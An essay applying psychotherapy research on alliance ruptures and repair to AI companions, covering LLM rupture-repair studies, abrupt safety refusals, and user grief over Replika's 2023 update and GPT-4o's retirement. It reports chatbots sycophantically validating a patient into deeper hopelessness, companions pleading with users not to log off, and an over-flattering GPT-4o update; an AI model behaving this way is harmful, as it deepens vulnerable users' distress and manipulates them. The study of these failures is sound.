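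In a rupture, a client moves either away from the therapist (withdrawal) or against her (confrontation). Zilcha-Mano and Muran see a trade-off between two needs. Someone who withdraws puts closeness to the other person ahead of what he wants, and someone who confronts does the opposite. Therapists also withdraw, for example by changing the subject, and confront, for example by lecturing.

### Signs of a rupture

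The Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) is widely used to find ruptures in recorded sessions. Trained coders watch a session in five-minute segments and score the ruptures in each from 1 (none) to 5 (very significant). *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* describes a 3 as a clear, textbook example. The original version of the 3RS lists seven markers of each kind of rupture, illustrated here with things the driver might do.

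| Kind | Marker | What the driver might do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Denial | Insist he isn't annoyed when he plainly is |
| Withdrawal | Minimal response | Answer "fine" and "I don't know" |
| Withdrawal | Abstract communication | Talk about how traffic makes everybody anxious |
| Withdrawal | Avoidant storytelling | Tell a long story about his brother's car |
| Withdrawal | Deference | Agree to the motorway without meaning it |
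| Withdrawal | Mismatch of content and feeling | Laugh while describing the crash |
| Withdrawal | Self-criticism | Say he is a hopeless case |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the therapist | Say she never listens |
| Confrontation | Complaint about activities | Call the driving diary pointless |
| Confrontation | Complaint about arrangements | Object to the length of the sessions |
| Confrontation | Complaint about progress | Say that after ten weeks he still can't drive |
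| Confrontation | Rejecting an intervention | Refuse to try the ring road |
| Confrontation | Defending himself | Insist he practised as much as anyone could |
| Confrontation | Efforts to control | Tell her which questions she may ask |

A 2022 revision groups the withdrawal markers under three headings: masking one's experience, avoiding the work and shutting down. Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024) used this version in *You can't really have a relationship with them because they just ask* to study a client who dropped out.

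*Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers of the 3RS found ruptures in almost every session when they tested it. Counting the sessions that contain a rupture is therefore not very informative, so coders also rate how significant each rupture is.

### What therapists do about them

The 3RS lists ten repair strategies. In four of them, the therapist deals directly with the work of therapy by clearing up a misunderstanding, explaining the reason for a task, changing the task or goal, or steering the client back to what they were doing. In the other six, she explores what happened between her and the client. She asks what he thinks and feels about it, describes her own experience of the moment, admits her part in it, or tells him that his guardedness makes sense. She may also link the episode to other moments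 between them or to a pattern in his other relationships.

Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old client who sought help for depression and a pattern of relationships with domineering men. Sessions ran smoothly, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep them that way, and he doubted that she was engaged in what she was saying. He told her so, and Liz replied that he was in charge because he was the doctor. When he asked what that meant to her, she said she needed to know exactly what he wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him. In the next session she began to talk about submitting to men who took charge. Her politeness towards her therapist was part of the problem she had come with, and he might have missed it if he had simply enjoyed the easy sessions.

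Therapists have little research on which strategy suits which rupture, according to *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024). Most of the evidence is about repair in general.

### Ruptures that alliance scores miss

Researchers can also look for ruptures indirectly, in clients' scores on alliance questionnaires. In one study that Safran and colleagues review, a fall of at least one point on the Working Alliance Inventory counted as a rupture, and a return to within 0.25 points of the score before the fall in three to five sessions counted as a repair. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* that this method, though cheap and suited to large samples, can miss withdrawal and ruptures that therapist and client repair within the session.

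Suppose the driver's average scores after four sessions are 3.83, 3.92, 3.75 and 3.83. In the second session he snapped at his therapist, but she apologised for pushing him and they changed the plan, so by the time he filled in the form he felt slightly better about her than before. In the third he agreed to a motorway drive that he had no intention of making, and he stayed polite both with her and on the form. Under the one-point rule, neither session counts as a rupture, but a coder watching the recordings would mark a confrontation in the second and a withdrawal in the third.

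Direct methods avoid this by having observers look for ruptures or by asking the client whether there was any tension. Asking may miss some ruptures, though. Safran and colleagues describe a study of 151 sessions with five patients, in which patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions and observers found them in 77%. The two sets of judgements were not significantly related, so the patients weren't simply reporting the most obvious ruptures the observers saw. Observers can also be wrong, for example by mistaking a quiet client for a withdrawn one.

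Studies of therapy chatbots measured alliance with occasional questionnaires, which could easily have missed polite withdrawal. A Wysa user who had given up on the exercises but still found the app pleasant might have rated the bond as highly as before. Researchers with access to the conversations could apply the 3RS to the text, but they would lack the tone of voice and silences that coders rely on. They would also have nothing to code if a user withdrew by closing the app an hour earlier than usual.

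### What repair predicts, and what it doesn't prove

Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran found that patients whose ruptures were repaired tended to do better than patients whose ruptures were not. The correlation between repair and outcome is about as strong as the one between the alliance itself and outcome. They published the analysis in 2018 and again in 2019 as a chapter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, with the same title as the 2011 review. Babl and colleagues later combined studies that measured ruptures directly and found that clients with more ruptures, or more intense ones, tended to do worse.

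| Relation to patients' outcomes | Evidence | Correlation (*r*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of ruptures | 11 studies, 1,314 patients | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Ruptures | 4 studies, 301 clients | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.13 |
| Training therapists in repair | 6 studies, 276 trainees | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The first correlation could arise because improvement produces repairs. Some of the studies count a repair whenever a client's alliance score dips and recovers. If the driver has a bad week, gives everything low ratings and then starts sleeping better, his score will recover even if his therapist never mentions the dip. Schenk and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.13 when researchers looked at early sessions and 0.38 when they looked at the whole treatment. That may mean that repair takes time to help, or that clients who are getting better for other reasons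 have had more time to show it.

The second correlation doesn't show that ruptures harm clients either. People who have trouble in most of their relationships tend to have more ruptures in therapy, and they may also recover more slowly regardless of what happens there. The evidence is also limited, because 12 of the 18 correlations that Babl and colleagues combined come from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, participants who had more ruptures in session 15 tended to improve less in the disorder but more in social functioning. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but this result is a reason not to assume that every rupture does harm.

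If repair itself helps clients, teaching therapists to do it should help too. The third row of the table, which covers this training, is therefore the closest thing to a test of cause and effect, and it shows no significant benefit. The interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one for repair. In 2011, Safran and colleagues reported a much larger figure for training, 0.65, but it compared patients before and after therapy, so it also included improvement from other causes.

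Training in repairing ruptures seems to change how therapists and patients behave in sessions. In one study that Schenk and colleagues describe, therapists learned about repair partway through treating patients with CBT. Afterwards they blamed and directed their patients less, and the patients expressed themselves more. Boswell and colleagues note that training was more closely linked to good outcomes in CBT than in psychodynamic therapy, perhaps because psychodynamic therapists already attend to the relationship.

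Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that a client gains more from a repaired rupture than from having no rupture. That would matter a great deal for AI companions, which rarely argue. But Eubanks, Muran and Safran compared repaired ruptures with unrepaired ones, which doesn't test whether a repaired rupture is better than none.

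### A polite withdrawal from a companion

Suppose the anniversary of her husband's death falls on Sunday, and on Friday evening the widow tells her companion that she is dreading it. The companion suggests writing him a letter. She answers, "That's a lovely idea, thank you. I'll think about it. Anyway, shall we do the crossword?" In 3RS terms, she may be withdrawing, first by deferring to the companion and then by changing the subject.

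A scripted reply treats her thanks as agreement and continues with the task: "I'm so glad you like it! You could begin with a favourite memory. Would you like three prompts to get you started?" The reply is friendly, but she must now either turn the idea down a second time or go along with it.

A reply that attempts a repair could run as follows.

| Part of the reply | Move |
|---|---|
| "Of course we can. First, though, you told me you were dreading Sunday and I went straight to the letter." | Acknowledges its own part |
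| "I may have this wrong, but 'I'll think about it' sounded like a kind way of saying no." | Names the possible rupture, as a guess |
| "If so, that makes sense. A letter might be the last thing you want this week." | Validates her guardedness |
| "How did it feel when I suggested it?" | Invites thoughts and feelings |
| "We can forget the letter and talk about Sunday, or just do the crossword." | Offers to change the task |

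The guess may be wrong, since she may have liked the idea and also wanted the crossword. The tentative wording makes it easy for her to say so. A companion that queried every "I'll think about it" would soon become tiresome and cause new ruptures, so the hard part is judging when to ask. Repair also continues after the reply. If she says the suggestion made her feel hurried, the companion has to slow down that evening and still remember what she said a month later.

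### How well language models recognise and repair ruptures

People also find it hard to notice ruptures. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling*, the plan for a trial of training in rupture repair, says that therapists often fail to notice ruptures or lack the skills to handle them.

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking with 22 mental health clinicians and trainees. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, based on examples in the 3RS manual, so that each contained one or two known markers. Each model judged all 21 conversations, and each clinician or trainee judged seven.

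The models matched the intended labels far more often than the experts did. All three chose the right one of six broad categories every time. Gemini chose the right one of 14 specific markers in 100% of the conversations, Claude in 95.2% and ChatGPT in 90.5%. The experts chose the right category in 73.4% of their answers and the right marker in 55.8%.

This doesn't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians. In one conversation that the researchers had labelled as defensiveness, a form of confrontation, all seven experts saw a minimal response, a form of withdrawal, so the label itself may have been wrong. Experts who knew the 3RS well agreed with the labels more often than those who didn't (80.2% against 63.5% for the broad category), while years of clinical experience made no clear difference. The test therefore partly measured familiarity with the 3RS. The experts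 also wanted more context than the short conversations gave. One pointed out that brief answers might be a sign of disengagement or just how the person always talks.

The models did less well at repair. Each wrote a reply to every rupture, and the experts rated these replies 2.99 out of 5 on average (Claude 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, with no reliable overall difference). Several experts thought the replies were a reasonable first step, and some said they at least didn't make things worse. The experts mainly complained that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. They also objected that the models assumed what the user felt instead of asking, and that many replies sounded like a textbook.

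Nobody rated the experts' own replies in the same way, so we can't tell from the 2.99 whether therapists would have done better. Lee and colleagues also found that the models drew on a narrower range of strategies, with Gemini offering to change the task or goal in 11 of its 21 replies. This was partly because each model was told to pick a single strategy, while the experts could describe several. With only one reply, a model also can't ask a question and use the answer.

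Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, allowed repair to take several turns. In their simulation, ALLY, a language model (GPT-6 Luna) plays both a CBT counsellor and the client. The software keeps a hidden record of whether the client's alliance is intact, slightly ruptured, seriously ruptured or under repair, and the counsellor has to infer this from the conversation. For a slight rupture, the counsellor checks in briefly and carries on. For a serious one, it pauses the treatment plan and works through four steps:

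1. It remarks on the change in the client.
2. It explores what the client found difficult.
3. It admits its own part.
4. It agrees with the client on a different way to continue.

One simulated client, Marcus, is afraid to go to the cinema alone. When the counsellor keeps asking for his exact thoughts, he says he isn't explaining it very well, then that it's probably nothing. The counsellor remarks that his answers have been getting shorter and asks how the questions have felt. Marcus says he felt pushed to come up with details. The counsellor admits it kept pressing and asks what would be more comfortable. It then changes its plan so that Marcus still maps a recent moment of anxiety but can describe it roughly, in his own way.

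Across 228 simulated sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 serious ruptures within two turns and 95 of 117 slight ones. Of the serious ruptures, 57 counted as separate episodes, and it resolved 55 of these. When Chai and colleagues switched off repair in a smaller set of sessions, an automatic rating of counselling quality fell from 4.84 to 4.22 out of 6.

These rates show that ALLY works as its designers intended, but they don't predict how well it would work with people. The simulated clients display strain through assigned markers, so they show it more clearly than many real clients would. A rupture also counts as resolved once the counsellor meets conditions written into the software, whereas a real user may still be hurt after a good apology. Twenty licensed therapists reviewed a sample of 20 episodes and gave mildly positive average ratings, between 3.52 and 3.72 out of 5, for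 the realism of the ruptures and the quality of the repairs and new plans.

### When a safety filter ends the conversation

A chatbot can cause a rupture by refusing to continue a conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a post on the social network RedNote by someone who had been confiding in a chatbot about trauma. The user felt "100% unconditional empathy" until an automated warning about self-harm interrupted, leaving them distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang call this *abrupt refusal secondary harm*. They argue that it can make people feel rejected or ashamed when they most need support, and may discourage them from seeking help again.

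The idea fits the definition of a rupture. The user wants to continue and the chatbot won't, so they no longer agree on the task, and the sudden change of tone strains the bond. A therapist who fears for a client's life also stops the ordinary work but, as Ni and Yang point out, stays with the client. Their article is a proposal rather than a study, however, and one anecdote can't show how often refusals hurt people or whether the hurt lasts.

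The Compassionate Completion Standard, a proposed way for chatbots to refuse in stages, borrows several steps from repair in therapy. The chatbot explains early on that it has safety rules. If a risky subject comes up, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's distress and explains in plain words which rule applies. It then offers at least two safe options, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to someone the user trusts, or planning a call to a helpline. It says that the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault. Finally, it checks that the plan suits the user and explains how to resume the conversation later.

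Ni and Yang recognise that these steps might prolong a dangerous conversation and want trials to check for this. Someone in immediate danger needs the helpline number first, even if that feels abrupt. Some of their sample wording also claims too much. A chatbot that offers to stay "within what's safe for both of us" implies that the conversation could endanger the chatbot, which may make a frightened person feel responsible for its safety.

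The comparison with therapy is weakest at the last step of a repair, when therapist and client change what they are doing. A companion can explain a filter kindly but can't renegotiate it, because the provider sets it. Therapists have fixed limits too, and a limit doesn't rule out repair if the harm comes mostly from how it is presented to the client. In ALLY, 75 of the boundaries that clients set were about how an activity was done, and only 17 were about the activity itself. Those clients are simulated, but if real users resemble them, explaining a fixed rule better could prevent much of the hurt.

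### Whether agreeable companions leave people out of practice

A common objection to companions is that they are too easy to get on with. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn to handle disagreement by having ruptures with others and repairing them.
2. An agreeable companion seldom gives its user a rupture to repair.
3. Time with the companion replaces time with people who would.
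4. Therefore, users become worse at handling disagreement, or less willing to face it.

The first premise rests more on theory than on data. Zilcha-Mano and Muran suggest that each repair gives a client practice in negotiating needs with another person, and that the skill gradually carries over to other relationships, but they say nobody has directly tested their framework. In this framework the benefit comes from repair, so a companion that quarrelled with its user without repairing the rupture would teach nothing. They also expect people who already handle relationships well to have few ruptures in therapy and to need little work on them. If that is right, an agreeable companion would do such people little harm, and any harm would be to those who find relationships hard.

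The second premise has better evidence. A third of the companion users in Elon University's poll said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and in the British steering trials, making a model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Some experts in Lee and colleagues' study defended agreement as a form of validation, but others said that it doesn't challenge a person's thinking or that growth may need conflict.

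Constant agreement can also do harm within a single conversation. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) had a simulated patient talk to three open-source mental health chatbots while a search program looked for conversations that went wrong. It found 67 failures, and the most common type, with 19 cases, was what the paper calls a validation spiral. The patient says that nothing matters, the chatbot replies that this is understandable, the patient discloses something darker, and the chatbot calls that understandable too. By about the twelfth turn the patient is more hopeless than at the start, although each reply looks kind on its own. Because the program was searching for failures, the count doesn't measure how often they occur, and the chatbots were small models, much less capable than current ones.

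But companions do come into conflict with users. They refuse requests, forget what users have told them, plead with people who want to log off, and sometimes change overnight after an update. It is doubtful that these conflicts give users the same practice in repair as a conflict with a person. When the driver's therapist takes her holiday in August, he has to accept that she has needs of her own, and he can tell her that he minds. A user who argues with a filter is dealing with a rule, and only the user's needs are at stake. Forgetting gives users something closer to that practice, because they can complain and see whether the companion makes amends.

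The third premise looks weak for the average user. The survey of Character.AI users found only a slight link between heavier use and less time with people, although giving up AI for two weeks raised social interaction a little. On the conclusion, the three-week Replika trial found no significant change in social health, but its scale didn't measure what people do in a disagreement.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from rehearsal. The people in Dunn's experiment who prepared with an AI were more likely to have their difficult conversation, so the AI led to more practice with people. We don't know from the study whether those conversations went well. A companion that plays the widow's sister as endlessly reasonable could leave the widow unprepared for her real sister. But a companion could also play her more realistically, since ALLY's simulated clients take offence, go quiet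 and push back, and therapists found them fairly believable.

The argument is therefore most convincing when people use a chatbot to avoid a conversation, and least convincing when they use it to prepare for one. The graduate student is avoiding one, because each time he asks ChatGPT whether a friend is annoyed with him, he puts off asking the friend.

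## Changes to a companion's personality

The ruptures described so far begin in a conversation, but a provider can also change the companion between conversations, without the user having said anything to cause it. Suppose the widow opens Replika and finds the same name, face and chat history, but her partner now answers in short, correct sentences and changes the subject when she is affectionate.

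A therapist might recognise this as a rupture. If the driver's therapist is curt one Thursday because she slept badly, he is hurt, but he knows she is the same woman, and an apology the following week may be enough. The change also resembles a transfer, in which he arrives to find that a colleague who has read his file has replaced her. The colleague has done nothing wrong, and in time he may trust her as much. Or it could be a loss, as if his therapist had died, and he would grieve for her however good the colleague was.

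These readings lead to different expectations about how the widow will react. If the change is a rupture, she would complain to her companion and respond to an apology. If it is a transfer, her bond would weaken and then recover. If it is a loss, she would mourn, find little comfort in the new version and want the old one back.

How a user reacts to a change depends largely on whether they think they are still talking to the same companion. De Freitas and colleagues use the term *identity discontinuity* for a user's perception that a change has made the companion a different one. They draw on studies of how people judge whether someone with dementia is still the same person, in which changes in moral character or personality mattered more than lost memories. If people judge companions the same way, keeping a companion's memories through an update matters less than keeping its manner.

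### When a client changes therapist

Patients often change therapists partway through treatment, because trainees finish their training and staff fall ill or take parental leave. *An understudied species* (Zimmermann, 2019) reports on 124 patients at a German university clinic who moved from one CBT trainee to another. Patients rated the alliance after each session on a scale from −3 to +3. Their ratings fell by 0.42 points between the last session with the old therapist and the first with the new one. They took about three sessions on average to recover, while the therapists' ratings took about five. Patients' symptoms did not rise significantly, and how long they had been with the first therapist made no clear difference.

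If companions worked the same way, the widow might be on good terms with the new version within a week. But the study included only patients who agreed to the transfer and came to at least one session with the new therapist. *Working with Transfer Clients* (Thompson and Marmarosh, 2016) cites older research in which as many as 69% of clients dropped out after a transfer. At that rate, a study that followed only those who stayed would leave out 69 of every 100 transferred clients. A strong earlier bond does not seem to make dropping out more likely. Clients who had spent a long time with their first therapist, or had changed therapist before, were less likely to leave.

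The results for treatment as a whole are mixed. Zimmermann describes a 1995 comparison in which transferred clients finished about as well as other clients, although their contentment dipped during treatment. *Examining Differences in Treatment Duration, Outcomes, and Therapeutic Alliance*, a conference poster by Shaw, Ko and colleagues (2023), reports that adults who changed therapist improved less than those who did not, while children showed no significant difference. Clinics don't transfer clients at random, so other differences between the groups could explain either result.

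A transfer between therapists goes more smoothly if the departing therapist is warm and talks through the loss with the client, and if the clinic arranges a meeting between the old and new therapists, according to Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025) in *Termination of psychotherapy*, a review of 67 articles. Thompson and Marmarosh advise the new therapist to ask about the old one rather than wait for the client to raise the subject.

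A transferred client also knows that he has been transferred. The new therapist has a different name and face, and she doesn't claim to have been there when the driver first described his crash. A companion's new version keeps the old name and may refer to old conversations as its own, so the user has to work out whether the companion they knew has been replaced.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

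On 3 February 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. This paid feature had let users flirt and have sexual conversations with their companions.

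Companions that had responded in kind now told users "let's change the subject". Some people who had never paid for the feature also said their Replika's personality had changed. Users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned there, according to Boles.

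### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o, restores it and retires it

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most people's accounts. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but some users complained that they had no warning they would lose GPT-4o.

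Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be moved to another model while seeking that comfort.

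OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure does not measure how much the model mattered to those users.

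### What De Freitas and colleagues found among Replika users

De Freitas and colleagues first surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. The respondents were unusual in that they felt about as close to human colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands.

Another 120 users imagined losing various things permanently. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more, so they do not seem to have used "mourning" just as a stronger word for annoyance with a product. The researchers recruited these users through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief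 executive, which probably attracted loyal users. The ratings are also predictions, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

The researchers also studied a real change, using 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative ones afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It barely moved over the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly around another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or updates in general are unlikely to explain the rise. Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

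Two of the researchers then read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the software's labels are rough. In 60 posts, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in 40, about losing it. If the 40 are among the 60, about two-thirds of the 60 described a companion that was gone, which fits the loss reading. The rest described one that had changed, which could fit a rupture.

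Forum posts can't show that identity discontinuity causes mourning, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with imagined updates. In one, 320 users of various companion apps read either that their companion was the same after an update or that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. The table gives the average mourning scores out of 100.

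| After the update, the companion is | No return offered | Return offered |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Cold and rejecting | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Offering a return reduced mourning for the cold companion by about 12 points, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. People offered a return still rated the cold companion 70 out of 100 on identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one. When the companion hadn't changed, the offer slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

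Improvements can disturb people too. In another experiment, 302 users each imagined one of three updates. When the update left the companion unchanged, ratings were 18 for identity discontinuity and 14 for mourning. They were 46 and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language and emotion, and 57 and 40 when it could now talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was in love with over 600 of them.

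When the companion became a better listener, people thought it was noticeably different, but they mourned the old one only a little more than they mourned an unchanged companion. A change in identity therefore doesn't lead to much grief unless it also damages the relationship. A companion that is different but still attentive may be more like a well-handled transfer to a new therapist, in which the client notices the change and continues with therapy.

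### From Replika to ChatGPT

*Nature Human Behaviour* published De Freitas's larger analysis, of 54,861 Reddit posts, in 2026. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Among posts about this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

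The size of the change for Replika is less certain than its direction. In the earlier paper, the daily average share of negative forum posts rose from about 25% before the update to 38% after it, half the rise in the other analysis. The two analyses found similar shares after the update but different shares before it, perhaps because they covered different dates or classified posts differently.

The rise may be smaller for ChatGPT because people are less attached to a general assistant, but the two updates also differed in other ways. Luka gave no warning, while OpenAI advertised its change. Luka's update also made companions refuse sex, which users could easily take as personal rejection. Many people use ChatGPT only for work, and a complaint that GPT-5 writes worse code would count as a negative post, so the rise from 20% to 33% includes complaints unrelated to companionship.

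*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first protest, published on X by 381 accounts using the #Keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some users had named their companions and thought of them as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

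Lai also found that grief and protest were partly separate. Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The first group was no more likely to express grief or attachment. It included only 31 posts, so the 52% figure is imprecise, but the results suggest that some users objected mainly to having no say. Patients can object to a transfer for the same reason, even if they would have liked the new therapist.

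Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all interpretable posts were mainly about finding an alternative. But people who found GPT-5 an acceptable successor would have had little reason to post under #Keep4o, so the hashtag can't show how many users made the transfer successfully.

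The loss reading therefore fits a visible group of users well, though they may not be the majority. They mourn and want the original back, and many don't regard the successor as a replacement. The best test of the transfer reading would be to have the same people rate their companion after each conversation, as Zimmermann's patients rated their therapists, but none of these studies did this. Replika's forums remained unusually negative for nearly a month. That may not be slower than a three-session recovery, since three weekly sessions take three weeks and the people who had adjusted may have stopped posting.

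The rupture interpretation has the least support as a complete account, because in a rupture both parties know they are still dealing with each other. It can still describe how a change begins, since the widow may spend Tuesday evening asking her companion what is wrong and conclude only on Thursday that he is someone else.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many #Keep4o users said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, panic, loneliness and romantic attachment to an AI. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

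| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the older and newer models. The newer models were better at detecting when a user was in danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

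The test doesn't establish that. No users took part, so it can't show what they were reacting to. ChatGPT users went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, and most were using GPT-5.2 by the final retirement, but the test used the smaller GPT-5-mini. The researchers reached all three models through OpenAI's developer interface, with the same short instructions and none of the memory that a long-term user would have built up. All three scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

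People's complaint could still be right even if the result holds for the models they used. The driver's new therapist could score as well as the old one on a test of empathy, but she might still miss his jokes, ask about his brother in the wrong tone and seem obviously different to him. An empathy score measures how well a reply responds to feelings, while a persona also includes humour, rhythm and habits of speech that other equally kind replies would lack.

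### Whom users blame, and who can repair the break

When the driver's therapist pushes him towards the motorway too soon, she can repair the rupture because she caused it and can explain why. When an update changes the widow's companion, the provider made that decision and knows the reason for it, but has no relationship with her that an apology could restore. She talks to the companion, and the new model has no information about why it replaced another, or even that it did, unless the provider supplies it.

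Users often seem to recognise this division. Many posts in Lai's collection accuse OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, of cruelty or betrayal. One user asked others not to hate GPT-5 because "it's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". On the Replika forums, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 after the 2023 update. The most common theme in Wu's collection, at 15% of interpretable posts, was how the company had responded and whether users could trust it.

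But users don't direct all their anger at the company. Some posts in Lai's study describe GPT-5 itself as ignoring people's emotions, and "rejection" was among the words most strongly associated with negative emotion on the Replika forums. A person can know that Luka changed the software and still feel that their partner rejected them. None of these studies asked users to divide the blame between the company and the companion, and a hashtag campaign aimed at a company attracts people who blame the company.

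Blaming the company may protect the bond. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, when a therapist disappears without notice, patients often wonder whether they caused it, even though they believe the therapist is at fault. The widow can blame Luka instead. She can be furious with the company and stay loyal to her companion, much as a client might resent a clinic for moving his therapist to another town. That loyalty gives her a reason to want the old version back and makes an apology from the new one less useful.

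A companion could still help with the handover if its provider gave it accurate information. It might say, "The company changed the model I run on yesterday. I still have the notes from our conversations, but I may sound different to you. Has it felt different?" This acknowledges the change and invites the user to talk about what she misses, as therapists who take over a client are advised to do. The researchers above did not test such a message. It would at least be more honest than claiming that nothing had changed, or apologizing for having been distant, which would make the companion seem responsible for a decision it didn't make.

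Only the provider can undo the change, and only if it has kept the old version. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer said that GPT-4o's character can't be reproduced because chance affects the personality each training run produces. Adding a warmth setting to a newer model is therefore like replacing a therapist with another who has a similar manner. Wu notes that developers could still use a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, but OpenAI had not released a permanent copy of the later version ChatGPT users had been talking to.

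Even fully restoring a companion's old personality might not complete the repair. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people with the option of going back still mourned more than people whose companion had never changed. In therapy, a client can learn from a repaired rupture that the relationship survives conflict. Users learned from Luka's reversal in March 2023 that their relationships depended on the company, which could take the old version away again.

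### The provider's case for changing a persona

Providers sometimes have good reasons to change a companion that its users love. Their case runs as follows:

1. A persona can harm users by flattering them, encouraging them to rely on it too much or missing signs of danger.
2. Some of the users at risk are strongly attached to it and would not choose to give it up.
3. A provider that knows this and leaves the persona in place shares responsibility for the harm.
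4. Therefore, the provider should sometimes change the persona even if its users object.

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable, and later listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, according to Wu. In Keeman and Keeman's conversation with a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Warmth and sycophancy rose together in the British steering trials, so a provider that reduces flattery may also make its model seem colder to users.

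The second premise is plausible, but these studies didn't measure whether the most attached users were also the most at risk. It would be unfair to treat attachment as proof that someone can't judge what is good for them, since the widow may be right that her companion helps her.

Similarly, a supervisor who discovers that a therapist praises every plan a client makes should tell the therapist to stop, even if the client likes the praise. But the supervisor would expect the therapist to explain the change and support the client through the disappointment. The argument supports changing a companion's harmful persona, but not doing so overnight or without explanation unless the danger is immediate.

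A danger to users doesn't justify changing more than the danger requires. The Italian regulator was concerned that minors could reach sexual content, but Luka removed that content for adults in every country. Luka may have had no reliable way to tell adults from minors at the time, which would make the wider removal easier to defend but wouldn't explain why subscribers got no notice.

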